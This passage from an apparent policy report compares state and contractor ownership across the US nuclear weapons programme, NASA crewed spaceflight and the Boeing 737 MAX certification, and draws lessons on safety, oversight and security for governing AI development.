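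Civilian control was an achievement too. Congress took the programme from the Army within eighteen months of Hiroshima, and a civilian agency has run it ever since.

The project's speed turned out to matter less than its leaders had thought. They believed they were racing Germany, but Hitler had decided in June 1942 against an all-out effort to build a bomb, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022). By the end of 1944, Allied intelligence had good evidence that Germany was nowhere near having one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat then left Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the weapons, but nearly all his colleagues stayed. Nobody in the project was responsible for checking whether its original purpose still applied.

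### Who ran the plants and who paid for the damage

The government owned the sites, but companies and universities ran them, as contractors still run the national laboratories that Lockwood defends. This arrangement, now called government-owned, contractor-operated, began because the Army lacked the expertise to run a plutonium plant. According to a federal appeals court decision, *In re Hanford Nuclear Reservation Litigation* (9th Cir. 2008), the chemical company DuPont at first refused to operate the plant at Hanford, in Washington State, then agreed out of patriotism to do it for one dollar. General Electric replaced DuPont in September 1946, also without profit.

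Later contractors did make money. At Rocky Flats, the government reimbursed Dow Chemical and then Rockwell International for hours and materials, and paid them a profit based on subjective performance ratings. According to the Department of Energy history, the contracts protected both companies from most financial risks.

Liability worked in a similar way. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 lets people injured by a nuclear accident sue the contractor, but the government covers the contractor's losses. The Ninth Circuit held that DuPont and General Electric could not escape liability by showing that they had followed government orders. *Federal Circuit Broadly Interprets Indemnity Provisions in the Price-Anderson Act* (2025), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, describes a 2025 ruling in which another appeals court extended the government's promise to firms that had no contract with it. The company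 in that case had bought radioactive material from an AEC contractor. Victims can therefore sue a company whose damages the government will cover, which gives them a better chance of being paid than the victims of many private polluters have. But because taxpayers bear the loss, the prospect of damages gives the company running the plant, and the official pressing it for more output, little reason to be careful.

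### Iodine from Hanford

Hanford made the plutonium for the Nagasaki bomb. Workers irradiated slugs of uranium in a reactor, let them cool, and dissolved them to extract the plutonium. Dissolving them also released radioactive iodine-131, which drifted onto pasture, passed into cows' milk and collected in people's thyroid glands. Iodine-131 loses half its radioactivity every eight days, so about a quarter remains in slugs left to cool for 16 days, and roughly one part in 2,400 remains in slugs left for 90 days.

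The scientists who designed the process knew this and set exposure limits, but longer cooling meant less plutonium. The National Academies found that urgency cut cooling to only a few days in the first few years, and that the short cooling time was the main reason for the releases. According to *About Exposure to I-131* by ATSDR, the federal agency that studies toxic exposures, the plant released an estimated 740,000 curies of radioactive iodine. (A curie is 37 billion atomic decays per second.) About 88 per cent of it escaped between 1944 and 1946.

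After General Electric took over, it asked the AEC for longer cooling times to reduce emissions, and the AEC refused. This reverses the roles in the model by Hart and colleagues, where the operator is tempted to sacrifice quality and a public owner can stop it. Public ownership removes a contractor's motive to sacrifice quality for profit, but it doesn't help if the owner wants output more than safety. General Electric may deserve slightly less credit than this suggests, because it was making no profit and most of the iodine had already escaped.

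Hanford's damage to health is hard to establish. Congress ordered a study of 5,199 people born near the site between 1940 and 1946, which the CDC describes in *Hanford Environmental Dose Reconstruction Project (HEDR)*. CancerNetwork's *Hanford I-131 Releases Did Not Increase Thyroid Cancer Risk* reports that thyroid disease was about equally common at every dose level. That is good evidence against a large effect, but it can't rule out that radiation from the site made some people ill. More than two thousand residents sued. In 2005, fifteen years after the first suit, a jury heard six test cases and awarded two people with thyroid cancer a total of about $545,000.

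In December 1949, a few months after the first Soviet nuclear test, the AEC and the Air Force made one release deliberately, to find out whether aircraft could detect a plutonium plant from its exhaust. *Nuclear Health and Safety* (1993), by GAO, the office that audits the government for Congress, describes this "Green Run". Hanford processed fuel that had cooled for only 16 days and turned off the equipment that normally washed the exhaust gases. About 7,800 curies of iodine escaped, roughly twice the amount predicted, and the wind carried it over populated areas. Iodine in the thyroids of some animals reached 80 times the local limit.

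Nobody warned the residents about the Green Run test, and the government kept it secret for almost four decades. One contractor official later said that the contractor had approved the weather that day, while another said that the Air Force had overruled the AEC. The test accounted for only about 1 per cent of the iodine released from 1944 to 1949, so routine production exposed people to far more. GAO also documented 12 other planned releases at American sites between 1948 and 1952, and warned that there may have been more, because the records were incomplete.

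### Rocky Flats and the cleanup

The Rocky Flats plant won national safety awards despite contaminating its surroundings. The National Safety Council honoured it in 1956, 1961 and 1986, and by 1985 its staff had worked 25 million consecutive hours that counted as safe. The first two awards were for hours worked without a disabling injury, a measure that does not cover plutonium in the soil. In 1959 staff discovered that drums of radioactive waste were leaking onto an open field. The plant did not admit this until 1970, when the wind was carrying contaminated soil across the Denver area. A fire in 1969 was the costliest industrial accident in the country up to that time, and led the plant to install sprinklers and more firewalls. In 1973 the Colorado health department, not the plant, discovered radioactive tritium from the site in a town's water supply.

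On 6 June 1989, about 80 agents of the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency entered the plant with a search warrant and stayed for almost three weeks. The Department of Energy suspended plutonium work that year and replaced Rockwell. A grand jury wanted to indict five Rockwell managers and three from the department, according to the Los Angeles Times (1993), but prosecutors had been negotiating a plea bargain with the company for months. In its own report, the grand jury (Special Grand Jury 89-2, 1992) accused the department and its contractors of running an "on-going criminal enterprise", a charge that no court tested.

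Rockwell pleaded guilty and paid $18.5 million. A House subcommittee calculated that this was $4 million less than the company had earned from running the plant while committing the offences, The Christian Science Monitor reported in *Panel of Congress Criticizes Deal With Bomb Plant*. Federal agents were able to search a federal weapons plant, which is a point in favour of the American system. But by then the plant had been operating for 37 years, and the penalty fell on the contractor rather than on any official.

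The cleanup of Rocky Flats went much better. The first estimate was more than $36 billion and 65 years. In 1995 Kaiser-Hill took over the site under a contract that tied most of its fee to measured performance. In 2000 the department signed a new contract with the company that set a target cost of nearly $4 billion and a target date of December 2006. Kaiser-Hill declared the work complete in October 2005, ahead of schedule and under budget, and a later GAO review of the reasons confirmed this. The result fits the theory of Hart and colleagues well, because a finished cleanup is far easier to specify in a contract than caution in a working plant.

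In May 2025, the department estimated that the remaining cleanup across the whole complex would cost more than half a trillion dollars, according to GAO's *Nuclear Waste Cleanup* (2026). Some of the waste comes from energy research, but weapons production left most of the worst sites. Expected costs for the largest continuing activities rose by about $75 billion in three years, though GAO says that treating some of Hanford's waste with grout, a cement-like material, could save up to $210 billion. GAO's *Hanford Cleanup* reports that the department expects that site alone to cost between $364 billion and $589 billion, with work continuing until 2086. In the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Financial Statement Audit* for fiscal 2025, the outside auditors accepted the department's accounts except for the estimated cleanup liabilities at Hanford and three other sites.

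A private company that left such a large cleanup bill would have gone bankrupt, and the public would have paid anyway. The government's fault was that it could postpone the expense for decades without entering it in any budget, which made each bomb look cheaper than it was. The Soviet programme contaminated its surroundings far more heavily, with no courts or free press to expose it, so how well nationalized development goes depends partly on institutions outside the programme.

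### Accidents with the bombs themselves

No American nuclear weapon has ever accidentally caused a nuclear explosion. This is the programme's best safety result, and it owes much to engineering. Designers at the government's laboratories worked to ensure that a fire or crash would not set off a nuclear explosion even if it set off the bomb's conventional explosives. In crashes at Palomares in Spain in 1966 and near Thule in Greenland in 1968, the bombs' conventional explosives went off and scattered plutonium, but there was no nuclear explosion.

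Luck also helped prevent an accidental nuclear explosion. In January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. One went through most of its normal arming steps. A safety engineer at Sandia, the laboratory responsible for the bombs' non-nuclear parts, reviewed the accident eight years later and concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe.

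The Defense Department's official list, published in 1981, contains 32 serious accidents with nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980. None caused a nuclear explosion, but this is only limited evidence that the risk was low. If each accident had carried a 9 per cent chance of a nuclear explosion, there would still have been about a 5 per cent chance (0.91³²) of none in all 32. The true risk was surely much lower, partly because several of the early bombs were not carrying their nuclear cores, but the evidence for this comes mainly from the weapons' designs and tests.

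### An agency that regulated itself

During the war, secrecy kept most of Congress from overseeing the project. The Army hid the spending in its general budget, and when Senator Harry Truman's committee on war contracts began to ask about Hanford, the Secretary of War persuaded him to drop the inquiry. Truman received a full briefing only after he became President in April 1945.

After the war, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy oversaw the AEC. Its 18 members could see secrets that other legislators could not, and they had unusual power over the agency. They also wanted nuclear energy to succeed about as much as the AEC did, and colleagues who had not seen the evidence were in a poor position to argue with them.

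In 1954 Congress opened nuclear power to private companies and gave the AEC two duties that pulled against each other: to encourage the new industry and to regulate its safety. The same commissioners answered for both, so a strict safety rule could count as a failure in the other half of their job. By the early 1970s critics were accusing the AEC of protecting the industry, and public hearings on emergency cooling systems for reactors showed that some of its own experts doubted its safety rules. The 1973 oil crisis added a second reason for change, because the government wanted one agency for all energy research. The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 gave regulation of civilian reactors to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the rest, including weapons, to the agency that became the Department of Energy. (How power companies performed under the new regulator is a separate case.)

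After the split, the department that set production targets still judged whether its own weapons plants were safe, and the new commission had no general authority over them. At Rocky Flats, the department agreed only in 1986 to let Colorado and the Environmental Protection Agency regulate its mixed radioactive and hazardous waste. This suggests that separating the promoter of a state AI project from its regulator would do little if the regulator could inspect private companies but not the state's own laboratory.

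Secrecy also covered experiments on people. In the 1940s, doctors working with the Manhattan Project injected hospital patients with plutonium to learn how the body excretes it. President Clinton appointed the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments to investigate this and other cases, and it reported after a year and a half, according to AIP's *Panel Releases Report on Human Radiation Experiments* (1995). The committee concluded that, with one exception, the patients injected with plutonium and similar substances were probably not told they were part of an experiment that could not help them, and so were unlikely to have consented. One committee member disagreed with this reading of the evidence.

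In its *ACHRE Report*, the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments also examined the Green Run and other secret releases. It judged the health risks negligible in retrospect, but found that secrecy had taken away residents' peace of mind and their trust in the government. It thought that something similar could happen again, because officials could still use national security to avoid public review. The government had released the first of the Hanford papers, 19,000 pages, only in February 1986, after requests from activists. The committee's work shows that a democratic state can investigate itself thoroughly, but this investigation came half a century after the first injections.

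### Spies and trespassers

Soviet spies obtained secrets that the Army had kept from Congress. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, gave Soviet agents a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945. The Americans had relied on Britain's vetting, which had cleared him despite his communist past. Theodore Hall, a young physicist, and David Greenglass, a machinist, also passed on information from Los Alamos, without knowing of Fuchs or each other. The Soviet Union tested a close copy of the American bomb in August 1949. Fuchs confessed the following January, after codebreakers had found references to him in Soviet telegrams. The Joint Committee estimated in 1951 that espionage had saved the Soviet programme at least 18 months.

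The spying happened in a closed military laboratory, with censored mail and guarded fences, during a world war. The spies were insiders with clearances and political convictions, and such precautions do little against people who are allowed in. Even with a stolen bomb design, the Soviet Union still had years of work to do on reactors and plutonium plants, whereas a thief with a model's weights would need only enough chips to run the model.

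The programme's physical security has also failed. Before dawn on 28 July 2012, three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through three fences at the Y-12 complex in Tennessee and reached the outer wall of the building that stores highly enriched uranium. They defaced the wall and beat on it with a hammer. Y-12 planned to spend about $150 million on security that year. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach* (2012) found that one guard had silenced an alarm without looking outside and another had failed to notice the intruders on his camera. A fixed camera covering that stretch of fence had been broken for about six months. Guards who heard the hammering took it for maintenance work.

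The activists did not get inside, and nobody stole any uranium. The more worrying findings concern oversight. One company managed the cameras and alarms, while another supplied the guards under a separate contract. Federal officials on the site knew about the backlog of repairs but believed they could no longer intervene under a new system of contractor self-assurance. One said they had been told to evaluate only whether the mission got done, not "how" contractors did the work. The site's good ratings were based on the contractors' self-assessments. Inspectors came to test the guards a month later, and the DOE Office of Inspector General found in *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials* (2012) that somebody had compromised the written test and its answers.

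The department had every legal right to control the site because the state owned it, but its staff lacked the knowledge and confidence to use that right. The same could happen at an AI laboratory where the contractor understands the models but the officials do not.

### The Manhattan Project as a model for AI

The analogy has supporters in government. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire advanced AI, and in February 2025 the Energy Secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Rebecca Gibbons (2026) cites both examples in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, where she argues that comparisons with nuclear weapons are misdirecting AI policy. She wants the US government to have more time and room to deal with the dangers of advanced AI. A crash programme to beat a rival would probably reduce that time and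 room.

Gibbons does find one part of the comparison useful, because she thinks one person has too much responsibility in both cases. An American President can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can decide whether to release a model that may eventually harm millions of people. Her point also counts against the idea that nationalization would fix the problem, since a single official still makes the launch decision after eight decades of state ownership and civilian control.

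Gibbons also points out that the government never offered its bombs to the public, whereas AI companies make their models available to anyone, and she expects much of the danger to come from malicious users. The nuclear programme therefore offers no experience of deciding whether and how to release a model, which is the most important decision for a commercial one. It is better evidence about a state project that kept its model for official use. Such a project would avoid many of the harms of public release, but it would share the weapons programme's secrecy and its single powerful customer.

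The historian Adam Tooze complains in *Against historic normalization* (2026) that people reach for historical analogies when they are uncertain, and tend to choose ones with a reassuring end. The arms race is comforting because everyone knows the world survived it. The Manhattan Project has the same appeal, as a story that stops in 1945 with the work done on time. But Hanford released most of its iodine during those same years, and Fuchs was already at Los Alamos.

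## Crewed spaceflight under NASA and its contractors

Crewed spaceflight allows a closer comparison of state and private ownership than the US nuclear weapons programme, which has always belonged to the state. NASA has obtained much the same service in two ways. From 1981 to 2011 it flew astronauts on the space shuttle, which it owned, and since 2020 it has bought flights on a spacecraft owned by a company. The official inquiries dealt with accidents and oversight rather than spying, so the comparison provides evidence about safety and accountability but little evidence about security.

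### The shuttle's leaking joint

Contractors did much of the work on the shuttle. Rockwell built the winged craft that carried the crew, and Morton Thiokol made the two solid-fuel boosters that helped launch it. NASA owned the vehicles, approved the designs and decided when to fly. In 135 flights, the shuttle launched the Hubble telescope and carried most of the American part of the International Space Station into orbit. But Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, and Columbia broke apart while returning to Earth on 1 February 2003. Each accident killed all seven people aboard.

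President Reagan appointed a commission under William Rogers, a former secretary of state, to investigate the loss of Challenger. Its *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* traces the accident back to 1973, when NASA chose Thiokol mainly because it was the cheapest bidder. NASA's evaluators had ranked Thiokol last of four on design and development. The contract reimbursed Thiokol's costs and added a fee that depended on NASA's rating of its work.

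Thiokol built each booster in segments and sealed each joint with two rubber O-rings, the second as a backup for the first. Its engineers expected the pressure of ignition to squeeze the joints tighter. In a 1977 test the joint opened instead, by up to 0.052 inches, which loosened the rings. Thiokol did not think this would cause serious trouble, but engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center did. In October 1977 one of them, Leon Ray, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". He also drafted two memos that his branch chief signed and sent to his superiors in 1978 and 1979, and the commission found no reply to either.

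Unlike the officials at Y-12, NASA had the relevant expertise. Its engineers understood the booster joint better than the contractor did, but NASA's managers set the engineers' advice aside.

### Normalization of deviance

On the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, hot gas burned 0.053 inches into one of the O-rings. It was the worst damage ever found on a primary ring in that type of joint, yet nobody reported it at the top-level review before the next flight. In December 1982 Marshall accepted that the second ring might not work as a backup and reclassified the joint as a part whose failure alone could destroy the shuttle, but flights continued. After gas damaged a backup ring in 1985, NASA imposed a launch constraint, a formal bar on flying until someone dealt with the problem. Marshall's booster manager then waived it for six flights in a row. According to the Rogers Commission,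 the officials above him who ran the shuttle programme did not know about the constraint or the waivers.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan later called this process the normalization of deviance. Engineers see damage that the design does not allow. They study it, find a reason to think the vehicle can tolerate it, and fly again. When the flight succeeds, they treat that much damage as normal and judge the next, slightly worse case against it. Vaughan argued that this could happen without anyone breaking a rule or knowingly gambling with lives, because each decision followed NASA's procedures. An AI developer would run the same risk if it released a model that had failed a safety test, saw no harm, and then used that model as the standard for the next one.

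Her theory explains the years before the accident better than the night before it. On 27 January Thiokol's engineers learned that the temperature at launch was expected to be about 26°F (−3°C), far below anything in their data. They told Marshall by telephone that NASA should not launch below 53°F (12°C). These engineers had not come to regard the danger as normal. But Marshall's managers resisted the advice, and Thiokol's executives withdrew it over their engineers' objections. As at Hanford, where General Electric had asked for longer cooling times, the contractor's first advice was more cautious than the government customer wanted.

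The warning went no higher. Stanley Reinartz, Marshall's shuttle manager, told the Rogers Commission that he had decided not to pass it on. The commission heard many hours of testimony in which no witness mentioned NASA's safety staff, then learned that nobody had thought to invite them to the call. It judged that the officials who approved the launch would very probably have stopped it if they had known all the facts.

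Columbia's loss began with foam insulation on the shuttle's large fuel tank. The design rules required that the tank shed no debris that could hit the orbiter, the shuttle's winged craft. But foam came off on more than 80 per cent of the flights for which investigators had usable pictures, and NASA gradually came to treat the damage as something to repair between flights. In October 2002 a large piece hit one of the boosters, and managers let the shuttle keep flying while engineers looked into it. On 16 January 2003 another piece struck the front edge of Columbia's left wing during launch. Engineers tried three times to get pictures of the wing in orbit, but managers did not obtain them. Sixteen days after launch, Columbia was lost when hot gas entered through the damaged edge as it came back through the atmosphere.

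The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that managers had reversed the burden of proof by requiring engineers to show that the wing was unsafe, rather than requiring proof that it was safe. The engineers could hardly do this without the pictures. The board considered NASA's culture as responsible for the accident as the foam, and linked that culture to years of tight budgets and ambitious schedules set by the White House, Congress and NASA's leaders. It also found close parallels with Challenger. Vaughan helped to write that part of the report, so it isn't fully independent support for her theory, but the record of foam strikes is strong evidence by itself.

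### Two fixed-price contracts

After the shuttle retired, NASA paid Russia to carry its astronauts while it looked for American suppliers. In 2014 it awarded contracts to Boeing and SpaceX under its Commercial Crew Program. Each company would develop a capsule, own it, and fly six missions to the space station. Prices were fixed, so each company would normally bear any overrun. NASA was both the customer and the certifier. It wrote the safety requirements, reviewed designs and test results, and would put its astronauts aboard for regular missions only after it certified the whole system.

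This gave NASA a strong position, because at first it was the only customer that mattered and the passengers were its own staff. A government that certified AI models but bought only a small share of their output would have less power over the seller, unless the law also banned the sale of uncertified models.

*NASA's Management of Crew Transportation to the International Space Station* (2019), an audit by NASA's Office of Inspector General (OIG), estimated the price of a seat on Boeing's and SpaceX's spacecraft. The auditors subtracted the cost of development, test flights and special studies from each contract, then divided the rest by 24 seats, four on each of six missions. If development and tests are included, a seat works out at about $179 million for Boeing and $104 million for SpaceX. The last 12 Russian seats NASA had bought by then cost an average of $79.7 million.

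| | SpaceX (Crew Dragon) | Boeing (Starliner) |
|---|---|---|
| Contract awarded in 2014 | $2.6 billion | $4.2 billion |
| Part for development and test flights (2019) | $1.2 billion | $2.2 billion |
| Estimated price per seat (2019) | $55 million | $90 million |
| NASA certification, due in 2017 | 2020 | None by late 2026 |
| Crewed test flights | One, in 2020 | One, in 2024, which returned empty |
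| Regular crew missions launched for NASA | 13 | None |

*NASA's SpaceX Crew-13 Launches to International Space Station* (Low, 2026) reports that the Crew-13 mission took off on 1 October 2026. SpaceX had setbacks during development. One of its rockets exploded on the pad in 2016, and in April 2019 it lost a test load when three parachutes failed. In 2019 NASA OIG found that SpaceX and Boeing were both at least two years late. It could not have known from the schedules that SpaceX would be flying crews within about a year.

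In 2016 NASA also agreed to pay Boeing $287.2 million more than the fixed prices in its contract for its third to sixth missions. Officials feared that 18 months might pass between Boeing's second and third flights with no other way to reach the station. NASA OIG calculated that the gap fell to 13 months once the second crew's time aboard was counted. Launching the first two missions one after the other, instead of a month apart, would have cut it to eight months, and starting them later would have cut it to three. Five days after NASA committed to the higher price, Boeing formally offered to sell it up to five seats on Russian spacecraft covering the same period, for another $373.5 million.

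NASA had not asked SpaceX whether it could fill the gap. Senior officials told the auditors that they believed Boeing would leave the programme without the extra money, and they wanted two suppliers. UPI (2019) reported that Boeing defended the deal partly by saying it now carried the up-front costs of each mission until NASA gave the order to proceed. The auditors accepted that the added flexibility had some value but questioned $187 million of the payments.

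### Starliner's test flight

Starliner first carried people on 5 June 2024, when it launched astronauts Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams toward the space station for a planned stay of one to two weeks. Both of its earlier uncrewed flights had run into problems. Before launch, NASA and Boeing knew of a small leak of helium, which pushes propellant to the thrusters, and judged it manageable.

During the approach to the station, five thrusters shut down and the capsule temporarily lost full control of its movement. Wilmore had to fly it by hand. *Starliner to Return to Flight by January, Fly Crew in 2028* (Emily B, 2026) explains that the software stopped using the thrusters because their pressure went outside its set limits, not because they had broken. Heat had turned some of the propellant to vapour, and swollen valve seals had narrowed the flow. The crew recovered four of the thrusters and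 docked. By then, helium was leaking from seven of the eight manifolds in the part of the craft that held these thrusters.

NASA tested similar thrusters on the ground for weeks and decided to bring the capsule home empty. It landed safely that September, though another thruster failed on the way down and left a critical system without a backup. Wilmore and Williams came home on a SpaceX capsule in March 2025, after 286 days. The decision to return the first capsule empty compares well with the ones in 1986 and 2003, when managers under pressure carried on. It was easier to make because a second supplier already had a working spacecraft.

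In February 2026 NASA published an independent team's investigation and classed the Starliner flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category, which it also used for Challenger and Columbia. Nobody was hurt, but NASA based the classification on the loss of control near the station and the financial damage. Spaceflight Now (2026) lists the root causes the team identified. NASA's "hands-off contract approach" had limited what it knew about Starliner's development. Boeing's systems engineering was inadequate, and it relied on subcontractors without overseeing them enough. The NASA office in charge had put its suppliers' success ahead of technical rigour.

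NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, admitted that the wish to have two suppliers had influenced engineering and operational decisions, especially during and just after the flight. Central Florida Public Media (2026) reported that there had been more than 30 launch attempts, which he said led to "decision fatigue", and that the argument over how to bring the crew home had deteriorated into unprofessional conduct.

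*NASA’s Commercial Crew Program Faces Schedule Delays, Cost Increases, and Safety Challenges* summarizes a June 2026 audit by NASA's inspector general. The audit found that NASA had been overconfident in Boeing because of the company's long experience in space, and had accepted its unrealistic schedules. NASA did not use its limited contractual right to see Boeing's flight simulator data, so it never fully analysed failures in the simulations. The auditors questioned another $127.9 million in payments for missions that NASA had authorized before anyone knew whether they would fly. *NASA audit puts Boeing's Starliner under an even bigger microscope* reports that the auditors recommended delaying payments to Boeing until NASA certifies Starliner, and that NASA agreed.

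Private ownership made some of this harder for outsiders to follow. NASA consulted Boeing and redacted the Starliner investigation to protect proprietary and private information, and the inspector general could not publish either company's price table. After the Challenger accident, the Rogers Commission had printed internal memos and questioned managers by name in public. Part of the difference is that Challenger killed seven people, which led to a presidential commission. NASA also took 21 months to decide that the Starliner flight was a serious mishap, a delay the inspector general blamed on ambiguities in the agency's own reporting rules.

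NASA plans to fly Starliner next without a crew, in December 2026 or January 2027. If that goes well, a crew could follow in mid-2028, according to Spaceflight Now's *NASA plans unpiloted Starliner test flight at end of year* (2026). That would be 11 years after the original target for certification.

### What made the difference

Ownership cannot explain why SpaceX did better than Boeing, because both companies own their capsules. It might explain why Crew Dragon has so far been safer than the shuttle, but the vehicles differ in too many other ways to be sure. Dragon sits on top of its rocket, away from falling foam, and can pull its crew clear if the rocket fails, whereas the shuttle's crew rode beside the fuel tank and had no such escape. The move to private ownership did not change NASA's habits. Managers in 2024, like those in 1986, wanted the programme to succeed and did not press hard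 enough on technical doubts.

The fixed price protected taxpayers from much of Boeing's overrun. The company had reported losses of more than $2 billion on Starliner by early 2025. Under a contract that reimbursed costs, Bechtel's launch tower for NASA's Moon rocket went from $383 million to almost $1.6 billion before NASA stopped the work, according to NASA Watch's *NASA OIG Does Cleanup On All The Artemis Changes*. NASA tends to reimburse costs when a project is hard to price, so the contract may not be the main reason for the increase. The weak oversight of Starliner's subcontractors fits the prediction by Hart and colleagues that a private owner will cut too many corners. But SpaceX worked under the same kind of fixed-price contract, and Thiokol's joint failed under one that reimbursed its costs.

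Having two suppliers probably helped most in the emergency. It let NASA reject a spacecraft it doubted without abandoning its astronauts, and SpaceX charged only $17 million to bring forward flights meant for Starliner. Yet NASA's determination to keep a second supplier gave Boeing leverage over the price and affected judgements about safety. Competition is also hard to maintain. NASA hired two companies at fixed prices to develop spacesuits, and one left in 2024 after receiving $37 million and delivering no hardware, according to The Journal of Space Commerce's *NASA OIG: Agency Faces Spacesuit Gap*.

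That leaves differences between the firms. SpaceX had been flying cargo to the station in an earlier Dragon since 2012, so it could make mistakes on flights that NASA paid for and that carried no crew. Boeing was building a new capsule, and in the same years it had serious trouble with the certification of its aircraft. NASA may also have watched SpaceX more closely because it trusted the newcomer less. But SpaceX is not always an easy supplier to certify. Turner (2026), in *No Manual Control, No Rescue Plan, No Margin*, describes an unresolved dispute over whether astronauts must be able to steer SpaceX's lunar lander by hand, and argues that NASA has little leverage to settle it.

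No analysis of only two companies can separate these explanations, because SpaceX and Boeing differed in experience, management, design and probably in how closely NASA watched them. The flight record is also too short to show whether Dragon is safer than the shuttle was. Counting its test flight, Dragon has launched 14 crews for NASA without a death. The shuttle lost two flights in 135, and a vehicle with the same loss rate would have about an 81 per cent chance (0.985¹⁴) of completing 14 flights safely. The shuttle flew 24 times without a fatal accident before the Challenger disaster. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that Dragon is safer would take about 200 consecutive flights without a fatal accident, and SpaceX plans to retire it by 2030.

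## Boeing, its regulator and the 737 MAX

Boeing is a private company that cannot sell an airliner until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies it. Many proposals for regulating private AI development would create a similar arrangement. But Boeing's own employees do much of the checking for the FAA, similar to how AI developers assess their own models. Two new 737 MAX airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people aboard. Investigators then looked closely at safety and accountability but had little reason to look at security.

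### A plane that needed no new training

The 737 dates from 1967. When Airbus began selling the A320neo, a more fuel-efficient version of its rival jet, Boeing put new engines on the 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. Airlines liked this because their pilots already knew the 737, and retraining them in simulators would be expensive. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) is the fullest account of what followed. In December 2011 Boeing agreed to cut at least $1 million from the price of each MAX it sold to Southwest Airlines if the FAA required simulator training. Southwest later ordered 200 and took options on 191 more, so a training requirement could have cost Boeing nearly $400 million.

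Boeing made avoiding simulator training a design objective for the 737 MAX. In 2013 its managers rejected a computed airspeed display that pilots could have checked against their instruments, partly because of its cost and partly because it might have led to simulator training. In 2016 the FAA accepted a computer course that it thought would take about two hours. Some foreign airlines asked for simulator sessions anyway. Boeing's chief technical pilot, who told a colleague that he saved the company "a sick amount of $$$$", talked at least one of them out of it.

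Hart and colleagues expect competition to protect quality when customers can judge it. Airlines could judge fuel bills and training costs, but not a hazard they didn't know about. Competition with Airbus therefore gave Boeing a reason to cut costs but no matching reason to be careful.

### One sensor at a time

The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and sat further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing countered this with software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. The plane had a sensor on each side to measure the angle at which the wing met the air, but MCAS used only one at a time.

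MCAS originally acted only in rare high-speed manoeuvres, and only when both the g-force and the angle of attack were high. In March 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds, where g-force is not a useful signal, so the angle of attack became the only trigger. The new version could also move the stabilizer about four times as far each time it activated.

Boeing relied on pilots to deal with any MCAS malfunction. It classed a false activation as a "major" hazard, which is less serious than a catastrophic one. Federal rules do not let a single failure cause a catastrophe, so a catastrophic rating would have ruled out relying on one sensor. Boeing followed FAA guidance in assuming that pilots would respond within three seconds, according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*. But in November 2012 a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten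 seconds to respond in a simulator and had found the result "catastrophic". Boeing recorded this in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. It did not repeat its analysis of possible failures after making MCAS stronger.

The chief project engineer who approved the stronger version told the House committee that he had not known about the single sensor, the test result or the possibility of MCAS activating repeatedly, although others at Boeing knew each of these facts. He had relied on the programme's engineers, none of whom he supervised.

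### Boeing employees acting for the FAA

The FAA delegates certification work through Organization Designation Authorization. It authorizes a manufacturer to run its own certification unit, where employees known as authorized representatives act on the agency's behalf. For each new aircraft, FAA engineers decide which systems to review themselves and which to leave to the unit. The representatives then check whether designs and tests comply with federal rules, and the agency relies on their findings when it issues the certificate. One FAA office oversees the unit, and a separate group decides how much training pilots need.

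Delegation lets the agency use engineers who know the aircraft, but those engineers must judge the work of the company that pays them. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of the representatives who replied had felt undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

In June 2013, Boeing employees decided to describe MCAS as an addition to an older system. They wrote in their minutes that calling it a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact", and a representative agreed to the plan. The FAA at first reserved the right to review MCAS itself, but late in the process it delegated final approval to Boeing, according to Insurance Journal (2020). On 30 March 2016, hours after Boeing approved a stronger version of MCAS, the FAA let the company remove the system from the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed did not know about the redesign.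 The House committee could not tell whether Boeing had coordinated the two steps.

In 2015 a representative asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, and in June 2016 a representative raised concerns about faulty readings after a test flight. Colleagues discounted the 2016 warning, and it never reached the FAA. At least four representatives knew about the ten-second test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the agency. The committee conceded that not every failure to inform the FAA broke a rule.

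Boeing's silence was only part of the problem. Courthouse News reported that FAA staff involved in flight testing knew about the changes to MCAS, but the agency's certification engineers did not. Those engineers reviewed the system in detail only after the first crash. Requiring companies to disclose more will not help much if nobody at the agency puts the information together.

Democratic staff wrote the House report, and Republicans on the committee called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. Republican leaders on the committee said in a statement carried by AJOT, a transport newspaper, that the FAA had followed its process. The Department of Transportation OIG, the FAA's official auditor, agreed in 2021. But it also found that the FAA had not fully understood Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until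 after the first accident, and that Boeing's unit did not ensure that its representatives were independent enough. Better enforcement might have been enough if Boeing had broken a sound process, but Boeing and the FAA followed the process and still certified a dangerous aircraft.

### The crashes and the months between them

On 28 October 2018, MCAS pushed down the nose of a Lion Air 737 MAX flying to Jakarta because a newly fitted sensor was giving false readings. A third pilot, who happened to be riding in the cockpit, told the crew to cut the electrical power to the stabilizer, and they landed safely. The captain reported several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention cutting the power. The next day another crew took off in the same aircraft, and MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the plane hit the Java Sea, killing 189 people.

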